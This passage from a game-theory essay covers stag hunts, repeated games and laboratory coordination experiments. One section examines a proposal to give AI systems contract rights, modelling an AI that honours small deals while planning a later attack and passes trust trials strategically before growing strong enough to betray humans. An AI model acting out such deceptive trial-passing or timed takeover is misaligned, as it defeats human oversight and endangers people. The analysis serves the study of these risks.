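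Both objections are weaker when players interact locally. On the circle, one mistake can end cooperation whether there are 100 players or 1,000, but the number needed to end defence grows with the population. With 100 players and a mistake rate of 10 percent among defenders, the rate among cooperators would have to be around 1 in 10⁵⁰ for cooperation to win, compared with 1 in 1,000 when everyone meets everyone. Weidenholzer showed that adding bad moves doesn't change the long-run outcome on the circle if the population is large enough. These results strengthen the case that defence wins in the running example, but they depend on players choosing best replies.

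### Copying successful players

A player who can't work out the best reply might copy someone who is doing well. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, found that such copying can make the payoff-dominant equilibrium win, even when it isn't risk-dominant. In their model, each player meets one random partner per round.

In a simple version, players who revise their moves copy whoever got the highest payoff in the last round. Suppose all 100 players are defending, and two of them cooperate by mistake. If chance pairs these two together, each gets 4, more than anyone else. The others copy them, and cooperation takes over. With a mistake rate of 1 percent, a given pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing two mistaken cooperators. With 50 pairs, this would happen about once every 200 rounds. Ending cooperation would take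 at least 50 mistakes, because at least two cooperators must be paired together as long as cooperators are in the majority.

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's version, players copy the move with the higher average payoff. Two mistakes can still start cooperation, though a third cooperator who met a defender would lower the cooperators' average payoff to 2.67. Ending cooperation takes about 20 mistakes, if every mistaken defender meets a cooperator. Cooperation therefore still wins by a wide margin, and Robson and Vega-Redondo found that convergence is relatively fast.

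Copying leads to cooperation in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model because two cooperators can happen to meet and do well before they face enough defenders to lower their average, and the players who copy them ignore the risk of meeting a defender. Mailath and colleagues' original rule can also be seen as a form of copying, because players switch to whichever move has the higher average payoff, but that average is taken against the whole population. Two cooperators among 98 defenders would average only about 0.04, so nobody would copy them.

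On a circle, the outcome of copying depends on how many neighbours people have. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer studied players who copy whoever earns the most among themselves and their neighbours. If they play only with the person on either side, the risk-dominant equilibrium still wins. A defender next to a row of cooperators sees only the cooperator at the end of the row, who gets 4 from two games, while the defender gets 6. With three neighbours on each side, the defender can see further into the row. In a row of six cooperators, the two in the middle get 20 each, while a defender gets 18. The defenders next to the row copy them, and cooperation spreads.

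Players can also learn about people they don't play with. If each person on the circle played with one neighbour on either side but could see two people in each direction, a row of three cooperators would be enough for cooperation to spread. The middle one would get 8, and the nearest defectors would see this and switch.

In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) consider another simple method, in which players imagine trying each move once against a random opponent, then choose the move that did better. These players reach cooperation from almost any starting beliefs, but only because Bairagya and Chakraborty changed the payoffs so that letting down a cooperator is worse than being let down, arguing that people care about their reputations. With the running example's payoffs, players using this method would cooperate with exactly the probability they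 expected of others, so the method would not push the population toward or away from cooperation.

### Choosing whom to play with

Defence spreads around a circle because cooperators can't get away from defenders. In Ely's *Local Conventions* (2002), players who revise their moves can also change where they live. Weidenholzer explains Ely's result with two islands, where people play only with others on their own island and care about their average payoff.

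Suppose all 100 players live on one island and defend. One moves to the empty island by mistake and plans to cooperate. This player does badly while alone, but anyone who follows and cooperates will get 4 instead of 3. The others therefore move too, so a single mistake leads everyone to cooperate. A defender who left an island of cooperators would attract nobody, so ending cooperation would still take about 25 mistakes. Ely also found that players cooperate for a significant share of the long run even as opportunities to move become extremely rare compared with opportunities to change strategy.

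Moving can also make the starting point more favourable. Jörg Oechssler found that a population that starts in separate groups is more likely to reach an efficient outcome when the groups are smaller and more numerous. Suppose 100 players choose their first moves by tossing a coin. In a single group, the chance that at least 75 cooperate is less than one in a million. If they start in ten groups of ten, there is about a 43 percent chance that at least one group has eight or more cooperators. That group will settle on cooperation, and players from the other groups will then want to join it.

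Cooperation has less of an advantage if the better island can fill up. Weidenholzer describes a model by Anwar in which each of two islands can hold only a limited number of people. With 100 players and the running example's payoffs, everyone defends in the long run if neither island can hold more than 75. If they can hold more, one island fills with cooperators while the people left on the other defend.

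The attraction of a small cooperating group also depends on people caring about their average payoff rather than their total. In total payoff, someone who left 98 defenders to join one cooperator would give up 294 to get 4. Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo consider players who add up their payoffs but lose some payoff for each connection they make. When this loss is small, everyone connects to everyone and the risk-dominant equilibrium wins, as it does when players can't choose their partners. When the loss is large enough, cooperators stop connecting to defenders, and cooperation wins. In Weidenholzer's version, with the running example's payoffs, this happens once the loss per connection exceeds 2.

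## Repeated dealings and starting small

In most of the population models, players have no lasting relationships with each other. Two players who deal with each other repeatedly can make their cooperation depend on past conduct. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma, where trusting the other player gives no reason to cooperate, into a stag hunt.

### How repetition creates a stag hunt

Suppose two sides play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each side gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. After each round, play continues with probability δ (delta), so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

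The table compares two plans for the whole relationship. In the first, which game theorists call "grim", a side cooperates until the other side betrays it and then defends forever. In the second, which they usually call "always defect", it always defends. Each entry is the total payoff expected by the side choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defends |
|---|---|---|
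| **Cooperate until betrayed** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defend** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

If δ is 0.75, the payoffs are 12 and 3 in the top row and 8 and 4 in the bottom row. Each plan is the best response to itself, so the choice between them is a stag hunt.

Cooperation is an equilibrium if, against a side that cooperates until betrayed, doing the same is at least as good as defending:

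R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cooperation is risk-dominant if it is the better plan against a side that is equally likely to follow either one. This means that the top row of the table must have the larger sum:

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) > T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The two δP/(1 − δ) terms cancel. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

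δ > (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6. The cutoff belief is now how likely the other player must be to follow the cooperative plan for it to be worth following too. This belief falls quickly above both thresholds.

| Continuation probability | Average rounds | Cutoff belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.2 |
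| 0.9 | 10 | 0.06 |

The cutoff falls because a side that trusts the wrong partner stops cooperating after the first betrayal, so it loses only P − S, or 1, however long the relationship might have lasted. A side that trusts the right partner gains more with every round.

The payoff for cooperating alone, S, appears only in the second threshold. If S were −10, cooperation would still be an equilibrium for δ above 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only above about 0.87. Blonski and Spagnolo, who proposed the second threshold, pointed out in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that the usual models of collusion and long-term business relationships ignore this payoff. They found that cooperation is often an equilibrium but risk-dominated.

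Blonski and Spagnolo also showed that if any cooperative plan risk-dominates always defending, grim does too, so comparing only these two plans is not arbitrary, even though players could follow infinitely many others. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, gives the same threshold because it does what grim does against a side that always defends.

### Which threshold predicts behaviour

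Experimenters create games of uncertain length by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether to continue. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used such games to test the two thresholds against each other. Two of their treatments had a continuation probability of 0.75. On a scale where joint defence is worth 0 and joint cooperation 1, a lone defender got 2 in both, but a lone cooperator lost 1 in one treatment and 8 in the other. The first threshold, above which cooperation is an equilibrium, was 0.5 in both, so it predicts no difference between them. The second threshold was 0.67 where the loss was 1 and 0.9 where it was 8, and cooperation was very low in the treatment with the larger loss. When the two thresholds gave different predictions, behaviour generally changed as the second predicted.

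Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, let people gain much more experience. They recruited 266 New York University students, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. In each round, two defectors got 25 points each, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the cooperator with 12. They varied the payoff for joint cooperation and the probability that a game would continue after each round.

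| Continuation probability | Payoff for joint cooperation | Cutoff belief | Cooperated in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | None (not an equilibrium) | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |

These are averages over all the games, and the differences grew with practice. After more than 100 rounds in total, 5.5 percent of students opened by cooperating when cooperation was not an equilibrium. The figure was 22 percent when it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 71 percent when it was both.

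A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In the seventh repeated game, 56 percent of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16 percent did when it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games.

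Passing the second threshold did not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation was risk-dominant in three treatments with a continuation probability of 0.875, but 86 percent of people cooperated in one and only about a third in the other two. The cutoff belief explains much of the difference. By my calculation from the payoffs, it was about 0.05 in the treatment with high cooperation and between 0.29 and 0.35 in the others. Cooperation became common only when the cutoff was well below 1/2.

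The thresholds also predicted beginners' behavior much less well. In people's first repeated game, 54 percent cooperated when cooperation was risk-dominant and 36 percent when it was not. From the pooled data, the survey estimates that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth. A developer and a capable AI system might not have fourteen earlier relationships to learn from.

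The choice of plans to compare matters when players sometimes make a different move from the one they intended. An earlier experiment with such errors found that the risk dominance of tit for tat did not explain when people cooperated. *It's Payback Time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, reanalysed the data using a similar plan that, unlike tit for tat, is an equilibrium, and found that the risk dominance of this plan did explain when people cooperated. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives another threshold for players who can talk before they start.

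Cooperation also depends on who is playing. In the experiments reported in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, people who cared about others' payoffs sustained high cooperation when they played only with each other.

### The contract-rights game

Salib and Goldstein use repeated dealings to argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and an AI could not enforce an agreement never to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to punish it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine design. In their model, each side gets 3 per round when both honour a deal. A side that breaks a deal gets 2, because the other can sue.

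Either side can still attack instead of trading, which ends play. The payoffs for attacking are those of their original prisoner's dilemma, but the peaceful alternative is now a long series of trades. If V is the total value of those trades to each side, the game is:

| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trade** | V, V | 0, 5000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Salib and Goldstein calculate that V exceeds 5000 after 1,667 rounds. They note that the game is then a stag hunt, and say that both payoff dominance and risk dominance favour cooperation. They are right about payoff dominance, but risk dominance favours cooperation only with more trade.

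| Rounds of trade | V | Loss from leaving joint trade | Loss from leaving mutual attack | Cutoff belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 5,002 | 1,000 | 0.17 |

At 1,667 rounds, each side would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade before trading itself. Peace becomes risk-dominant only if trade lasts more than 2,000 rounds. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to continue far longer and become enormously valuable, in which case their conclusion holds. In the smaller example in their appendix, however, the two equilibria tie, although Salib and Goldstein call cooperation the only risk-dominant one. Three rounds of trade are worth 12, attacking a trader yields 10, mutual attack yields 2 and trading with an attacker yields 0, so a player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2.

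These totals count a trade in the distant future as much as one today. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, or the players discount each later round by that factor, V is 3/(1 − δ). Peace is then an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.9994, and risk-dominant if δ is above 0.9995. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. But if δ is below 0.9994, no number of rounds makes peace an equilibrium. At 0.999, for example, even endless trade is worth only 3000.

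These figures are more demanding when rounds are longer. If the sides traded every day, a δ of 0.9995 would allow about a 17 percent chance each year of trade ending. If they traded once a week, it would allow less than 3 percent.

The laboratory results apply better to the small deals than to the decision whether to attack. A student whose partner defended could defend in the next round, so trusting the wrong partner did little harm. A side that trades with an attacker in this game loses everything at once and can't respond. If humans' payoff from being attacked were −5000 instead of 0, trade would still be an equilibrium once V passed 5000, but their cutoff would stay above 1/2 until V reached 11,000.

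Salib and Goldstein add two conditions. The first is that nobody knows in advance when trade will end. Suppose both sides know which round will be the last, and an attacker keeps what it has already earned. In the last round, attacking a trader yields 5000 and trading yields 3, so both attack. They then have no future trade to protect in the round before, so they attack in that round too, and so on back to the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette report in their survey that people don't reason all the way back like this, but that cooperation typically collapses near a known end.

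The second condition is that human labour keeps some value to the AI. The two sides could begin by trading resources, but once each had what it valued most, they would need something else to exchange. Humans could then offer work, such as maintaining servers, as long as the AI had better uses for its own computing power.

If the AI's gain from each trade fell from 3 to 1, it would need more than 5,000 rounds to prefer trade to attacking a peaceful opponent. The AI could also attack early just because it expected its gains to fall. If it expected robots to replace its human workers after 1,000 rounds, it would have only 3,000 left to gain from trade, which is less than the 5,000 needed to make trade the better choice.

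Salib and Goldstein draw their evidence that trade can prevent violence from relations between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, the two groups had reason to expect to still be living beside each other decades later.

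### Why small stakes can help

Small deals might also let the two sides learn about each other before they have much to lose. Joel Watson modelled partnerships that start small, and James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) studied the idea in a prisoner's dilemma played twice.

A small first round helps because the player can use what they learn from it when the stakes are higher. Smaller stakes do not by themselves make cooperation more attractive. If every payoff in the running example were a tenth as large, the cutoff would still be 3/4.

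Suppose a developer with the payoffs of the running example thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an AI system always cooperates and a 40 percent chance that it always defends. In a single round, the developer should defend. Now suppose a trial round at a tenth of the full stakes comes first. Compared with defending, cooperating in the trial gains 0.1 if the system cooperates and loses 0.3 if it defends, an average loss of 0.06. But the developer learns which kind of system it has, and there is a 60 percent chance that it can then cooperate safely at full stakes and gain 1. This adds 0.6 on average, so the trial is worth 0.54 overall. If both rounds were at full stakes, the average loss in the first would be 0.6, which would cancel out the benefit of learning.

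More generally, let q be the developer's confidence in the system and k the size of the trial as a share of the full stakes. When q is too low for the developer to cooperate at full stakes without a trial, the trial is worthwhile if

q(1 + k) ≥ 3k(1 − q), or q ≥ 3k/(1 + 4k).

The developer needs to be only about 21 percent sure of the system to run a trial at a tenth of the stakes, and only about 3 percent sure at a hundredth.

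A trial must be one in which an AI that plans to attack later would behave differently from one that doesn't. Enforceable contracts may not meet this condition. Salib and Goldstein suggest that repeated small deals could build long-run trust, but in their model an AI that plans to attack later also gets 3 for honouring a deal and 2 for breaking it, so it would honour every deal until it attacked. Court enforcement makes small deals safe, but it also means that honouring them is weak evidence of what the AI would do if no court could punish it.

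### An opponent that can wait

A system that understands the purpose of a trial has a reason to pass it. Suppose the untrustworthy system gets 5 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Betraying the developer would gain it 0.1 in the trial, but 2 at full stakes if the developer still trusted it.

If such a system always waited, passing the trial would prove nothing, so the developer should defend afterwards, and the system would have no reason to wait. In equilibrium, it betrays the developer in the trial half the time. A system that passes is therefore 75 percent likely to be trustworthy, which is exactly the developer's cutoff. The developer then cooperates at full stakes 5 percent of the time, which makes the system indifferent between betraying early and waiting. The value of the trial to the developer falls from 0.54 to 0.02.

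*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* draws a similar distinction between people who cooperate only because of what they expect from future dealings and people who would cooperate anyway. The two groups can behave identically while the relationship is worth keeping. If the reward for betrayal stays the same, patience makes a strategic partner reliable because a patient partner has more future cooperation to lose. If the reward grows, patience also makes the partner willing to cooperate until the reward is large enough to justify betrayal.

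In the contract-rights game, suppose δ is 0.9995, which makes future trade always worth 6,000. An AI that could get 5,000 by attacking now would rather trade forever. But suppose it could use its earnings to grow stronger, so that an attack after 1,000 rounds would yield 10,000. At the outset, a plan to trade until then and attack would be worth about 8,400 to the AI, more than either attacking now or trading forever. Humans who foresaw this would expect only about 2,400 from trading until the attack, so they would do better to attack a peaceful AI at once. The AI could foresee that too, so peace would fail from the start.

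Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make an eventual conflict worse by giving an AI time and money to grow stronger. They reply that rights would not make conflict more likely, because both sides would attack anyway without rights. That reply depends on their assumption that the two sides start in a prisoner's dilemma. If they start in a stag hunt, or if the AI is still too weak to attack, peace might last even without rights, which would give the AI the means to become more dangerous.

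Their remedies aim to make attacking worth less to the AI than further trade. An AI could lose its rights if it bought weapons or political influence, or improved its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. They would base the penalty for a breach on how much it helped the AI gain power, since the breach might do no immediate harm. They also propose that humans strengthen their defences, and note that even an unreliable way to shut the AI down would help. In the example, if a shutdown system had an even chance of stopping the attack and leaving the AI with nothing, the expected payoff from attacking after 1,000 rounds would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and the AI would do better to keep trading.

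## What people do in laboratory stag hunts

In the running example, payoff dominance favours joint cooperation, while risk dominance, global games and best-reply play in a large population all favour joint defence. Since the late 1980s, economists have tested such predictions by having people, usually students, play stag hunts for money. Players in the experiments described here could not message each other, and most played many rounds.

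### Large groups and pairs

In the best-known experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group, much as a hunt fails if one hunter leaves. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives a student's pay per round, in dollars, as

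0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each got $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each got $0.70. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got $0.10. The game has seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort, and everyone earns more in those with higher effort.

The same students then played several variations.

| Version | Players | Result |
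|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 14–16 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Effort costs nothing | 14–16 | 84% chose effort 7 at first, and 96% reached it by the fifth round |
| Original payoffs again | 14–16 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Original payoffs, new partner each round | Pairs | No clear trend |
| Original payoffs, same partner throughout | Pairs | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

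Almost everyone chose 7 when effort was free, so Crawford attributes the collapse to doubt about what others would do rather than to confusion about the payoffs. Success with free effort didn't help the groups once effort had a cost again. One likely reason is that choosing 7 carried no risk when it was free, so the students learned nothing about whether the others would take one.

The payoffs also show why group size matters so much. Raising your effort by one step costs 10 cents, and it earns 20 cents if everyone else makes at least that much effort, so it is worthwhile if you think the chance that they all will is at least 50 percent. A student with one partner needs to be only 50 percent sure of that partner. In a group of 15, a student who thinks the others choose independently must be about 95 percent sure of each of them.

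These results are hard to explain by payoff dominance, because the argument for the better equilibrium is the same for 15 players as for two. Risk dominance doesn't explain the success of the fixed pairs either. If two players consider only efforts 7 and 1, a player who alone deviates from either equilibrium loses 60 cents, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Students in fixed pairs could put up with a bad round or two while showing a partner what to do. Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton found evidence of this in a two-player stag hunt in 2001. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, report that 60 percent of Clark and Sefton's players cooperated in the first round if they would keep the same partner, compared with 30 percent if they would not. Nobody had yet seen anyone else's choice, so the difference must have come from what players expected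 to gain later.

### How the first round can decide the rest

In 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published similar experiments in which pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. In the main version, groups of nine students each earned

0.60 + 0.10 × (median effort) − 0.05 × (median effort − own effort)².

Each player still earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but these groups did not move to either extreme. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, they settled completely within five or ten rounds on the equilibrium set by their first-round median.

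A student who moves one step from the group's effort loses 5 cents and can't change a settled median alone, so an accidental starting point can last. In the lowest-effort game, a single student who chooses 1 makes any higher effort by the others a waste of money, so a good start is much harder to preserve.

A group's choices may persist partly for reasons other than its history. Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group of unusually cautious people would make low choices in every round, even if they ignored earlier rounds.

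### The running example in the laboratory

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross ran some of the first experiments with two-player stag hunts. In 1990, they placed a stag hunt inside a larger game with a third move that was never a player's best choice. According to Devetag and Ortmann, players did not always settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In 1992, the economists used a plain stag hunt in which joint cooperation paid 1,000, cooperating alone paid 0 and defending paid 800. Thirty people played 22 rounds with changing partners and chose to defend the great majority of the time.

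Cooper and his colleagues concluded that coordination failures always occur, but later experiments gave very different results. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight experiments with 970 people, none of whom kept the same partner throughout. Several of these experiments used games in which defending yields the same payoff whatever the other player does. The table gives the payoffs of these games in the units of the running example, so that joint cooperation yields 4 and cooperating alone yields 0.

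| Payoff for defending | Cutoff belief | People | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 | Range across sessions in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | One session |
| 2 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 2.75 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| 3.2 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0–50% |

The fourth row is the running example, which three of the experiments used. After seven rounds, 56 percent of the players were still cooperating, although joint defence is risk-dominant. Sessions differed widely, though. By the eighth round, everyone was cooperating in at least one session and nobody was in at least one other, so the average would have been a badly wrong forecast for both.

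Cooperation became less common across the five games as the cutoff rose, and experience strengthened the pattern. Payoff dominance alone would have led nearly everyone to cooperate in all five, while risk dominance alone would have eliminated cooperation once defending paid more than 2. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same decline in cooperation as the cutoff rose across all the pooled games. By the eighth round, once they knew the cutoff, knowing which equilibrium was risk-dominant did not improve their prediction of how many people would cooperate.

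### When the cutoff stays the same

*Playing safe in coordination games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2003) compared games with different levels of risk dominance and payoff dominance. People's choices changed with the level of risk dominance but not with the level of payoff dominance. Devetag and Ortmann note, however, that people still chose the payoff-dominant move more often than not. Players' choices also depended on what they had seen others do, whether or not they kept the same partner.

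One of these games had the same cutoff as the running example, 0.75, but smaller deviation losses. In the running example's units, two cooperators got 4 each, two defenders got 3 each, a lone cooperator got 1.5 and a lone defender got 3.5. Among the 40 people who played it with changing partners, cooperation fell from 47 percent in the first round to 20 percent in the eighth, well below the 56 percent in the running example.

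Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck studied this directly in 2001, using three games with the same cutoff of 0.8 but different penalties for making the wrong move. Groups of eight played 75 rounds with randomly changing partners, and 64 people played each game. The last row of the table also includes a later repetition of that row's game by other researchers.

| Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defend alone | Both defend | Cost of the wrong move (against a cooperator / a defender) | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 |
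|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 10 / 40 | 53% | 31% |
| 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 5 / 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 3 / 12 | 75% | 71% |

Devetag and Ortmann report that play settled down faster when the wrong move reduced payoffs by more. This makes sense if people adjust more quickly to larger losses, and with a cutoff of 0.8 they usually adjust towards defence. However, moving from joint defence to joint cooperation is worth only 5 in the first game but 33 in the last, so some people may have cooperated more just because they had more to gain.

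### Sixteen games at once

Most of the pooled games had cutoffs between 2/3 and 0.8, and cooperation was risk-dominant in only two of them. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with a much wider range of cutoffs. In its main version, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Joint cooperation always paid 90 and joint defection 60, but the payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone varied. The table shows half of the games.

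| Cutoff belief | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

Risk dominance predicted behavior better here than in the earlier experiments. By the last round, a majority cooperated in seven of the 16 games, and cooperation was risk-dominant in all seven. But it was also risk-dominant in the game with a cutoff of 0.47, where only 40 percent cooperated. In a game with a cutoff of 0.43, more than 90 percent ended up cooperating in one session and fewer than 20 percent in another. Lowering the cutoff further below 1/2 made cooperation much more common, but changes above 1/2 made little difference. Results from repeated prisoner's dilemmas show a similar pattern.

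Playing many games at once seems to have changed how people played each of them. When other students played only the game with a cutoff of 0.62, cooperation became more common with experience and reached high levels, even though joint defection was risk-dominant. The simplicity of playing a single game does not seem to explain this, because Dal Bó and colleagues got much the same results from a version with five moves instead of two. In the first round of the 16-game version, however, people cooperated more in games shown next to games that favoured cooperation. The payoffs of a game are therefore not enough to predict how people will play it.

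Most defenders seem to have been worried about their partners rather than unusually averse to gambling. To test whether dislike of risk explained their choices, Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances of winning $35 instead of in cash, so that 90 points meant a 90 percent chance. Under this scheme, anyone who wants the prize should maximise expected points, however cautious they are about money. These students behaved almost exactly like those in the main version.

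People don't always cooperate, even when the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In a two-player game described in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the subjects chose the move belonging to such an equilibrium.

### Learning from similar games

Experience with a variety of stag hunts can lead people to cooperate in games where risk dominance favours defence. Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio showed this in 2000 with groups of eight who played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. The payoff was always 1 for joint cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone, but the payoff for defending changed at random each round between 0 and 1. The researchers also shuffled the labels and positions of the moves, so players couldn't simply repeat a move that had worked before.

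With these payoffs the cutoff is x, so cooperation is risk-dominant when x is below 1/2. In the first ten rounds, people cooperated 85 percent of the time when x was below 1/2 and 65 percent when it was above. In the last ten, these figures rose to almost 100 percent and about 90 percent. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that the design made people look for a general principle. It probably also helped that about half the rounds were easy, with both standards favouring cooperation, and that players knew they would keep meeting the same seven people.

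David Cooper heard Van Huyck present this work and asked whether a group that had learned to cooperate would also succeed in the lowest-effort game. Van Huyck thought it would, Cooper thought it would not, and they bet $5 on it (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017, *Coordination and Transfer*). They had two groups of eight play the varied stag hunts, and both learned to cooperate. Both groups then played the lowest-effort game and quickly fell to the lowest effort.

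Cooper and Van Huyck thought this was too hard a test, because even if each player has an 80 percent chance of following the lesson from the stag hunts, the chance that all seven others will follow it is only 21 percent. They then designed an easier test, in which players did best by matching the lowest of the other seven players' choices, the highest, or one in between, with the target changing at random each round. People who had first played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than people who had not, and groups that had learned to cooperate chose the highest. How people had played at the start of the stag hunts predicted little about their choices in this test, so they seem to have learned something from the stag hunts rather than been cooperative all along.

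Applying lessons from one game to another can also do harm. Among people without the stag-hunt experience, those who played the changing version chose lower numbers than those whose rule stayed fixed. The gap was largest when the rule was forgiving, as when a player had to match only the highest choice. People treated rounds with different rules as more alike than they were, so results under a harsh rule made them too cautious under a forgiving one.

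### Preventing and reversing failure

Raising the reward for coordination can help a group that has already failed to coordinate. Cooper and Van Huyck describe a 2006 experiment in which Jordi Brandts and David Cooper had groups play a lowest-effort game whose payoffs made high effort very unattractive, then increased the reward for coordinating on higher effort. When they later restored the original payoffs, groups that had coordinated at a high level did not fall all the way back.

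This result contrasts with the collapse that followed free effort in 1990. Making an effort is still somewhat risky when the reward is higher, so people who see others do it may learn that those others are willing to take the risk. Group size may also explain the difference, because a higher reward helps small groups much more than large ones. With the 1990 payoffs, doubling the reward from 20 to 40 cents per step would lower the required chance that everyone else will match a player's effort from 1/2 to 1/4. The required confidence in each of the other players would then fall from 79 to 63 percent in a group of four, but only from 95 to 91 percent in a group of 15.

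A large group can avoid this problem by starting small and adding members slowly, so that confidence builds one person at a time. Roberto Weber showed in 2006 that groups that learned to coordinate while small could keep coordinating as they grew. Devetag and Ortmann stress that newcomers had to know about the group's past success. Suppose a group of 14 has been choosing effort 7 in the 1990 game and adds a fifteenth member. If the existing members are 98 percent sure of each other, each needs to be only about 65 percent sure of the newcomer to keep choosing 7. In a group of fifteen strangers, each would need to be 95 percent sure of every other member.

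Success in an easier game can have a similar effect. According to Cooper and Van Huyck, Giovanna Devetag found that people did better in the lowest-effort game after they had coordinated in a game that needed only a certain number of participants. Timothy Cason and colleagues found that experience with the median game also helped people in the lowest-effort game, but that experience with the lowest-effort game did not change how they played the median game.

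Other remedies reduce what players lose if they try higher effort and the group does not follow. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart gave people more rounds but paid them less for each, so a failed attempt cost little. This improved coordination, but not every group reached the highest effort level. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered 101 effort levels instead of seven, and groups tended to raise their effort in small steps. Showing people everyone's choices, rather than only the lowest effort, also seems to help in small groups, although the evidence is mixed.

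The behavioural economist Colin Camerer wrote in 2003 that coordination failure "is common". Three years later, Devetag and Ortmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that it is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", inside and outside the laboratory. They argued that most of the changes that prevent failure, such as letting people talk or deal with each other repeatedly, also make experiments more like ordinary life. This seems right for people who can use these remedies. It applies less to large groups that can't, and many researchers have replicated the collapse to the lowest effort in groups of 6 to 14.

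### Students, small stakes and no ruin

Most of the evidence comes from students at a few universities, and other people may react differently to being let down. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) describes an experiment by Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey in which men in India repeatedly played a stag hunt. High-caste men were significantly less likely than low-caste men to coordinate on the better equilibrium. After cooperating when their partner did not, they were also 29 percentage points less likely to keep trying. The researchers attribute both differences to how the high-caste men saw the loser's payoff, though it was the same for everyone.

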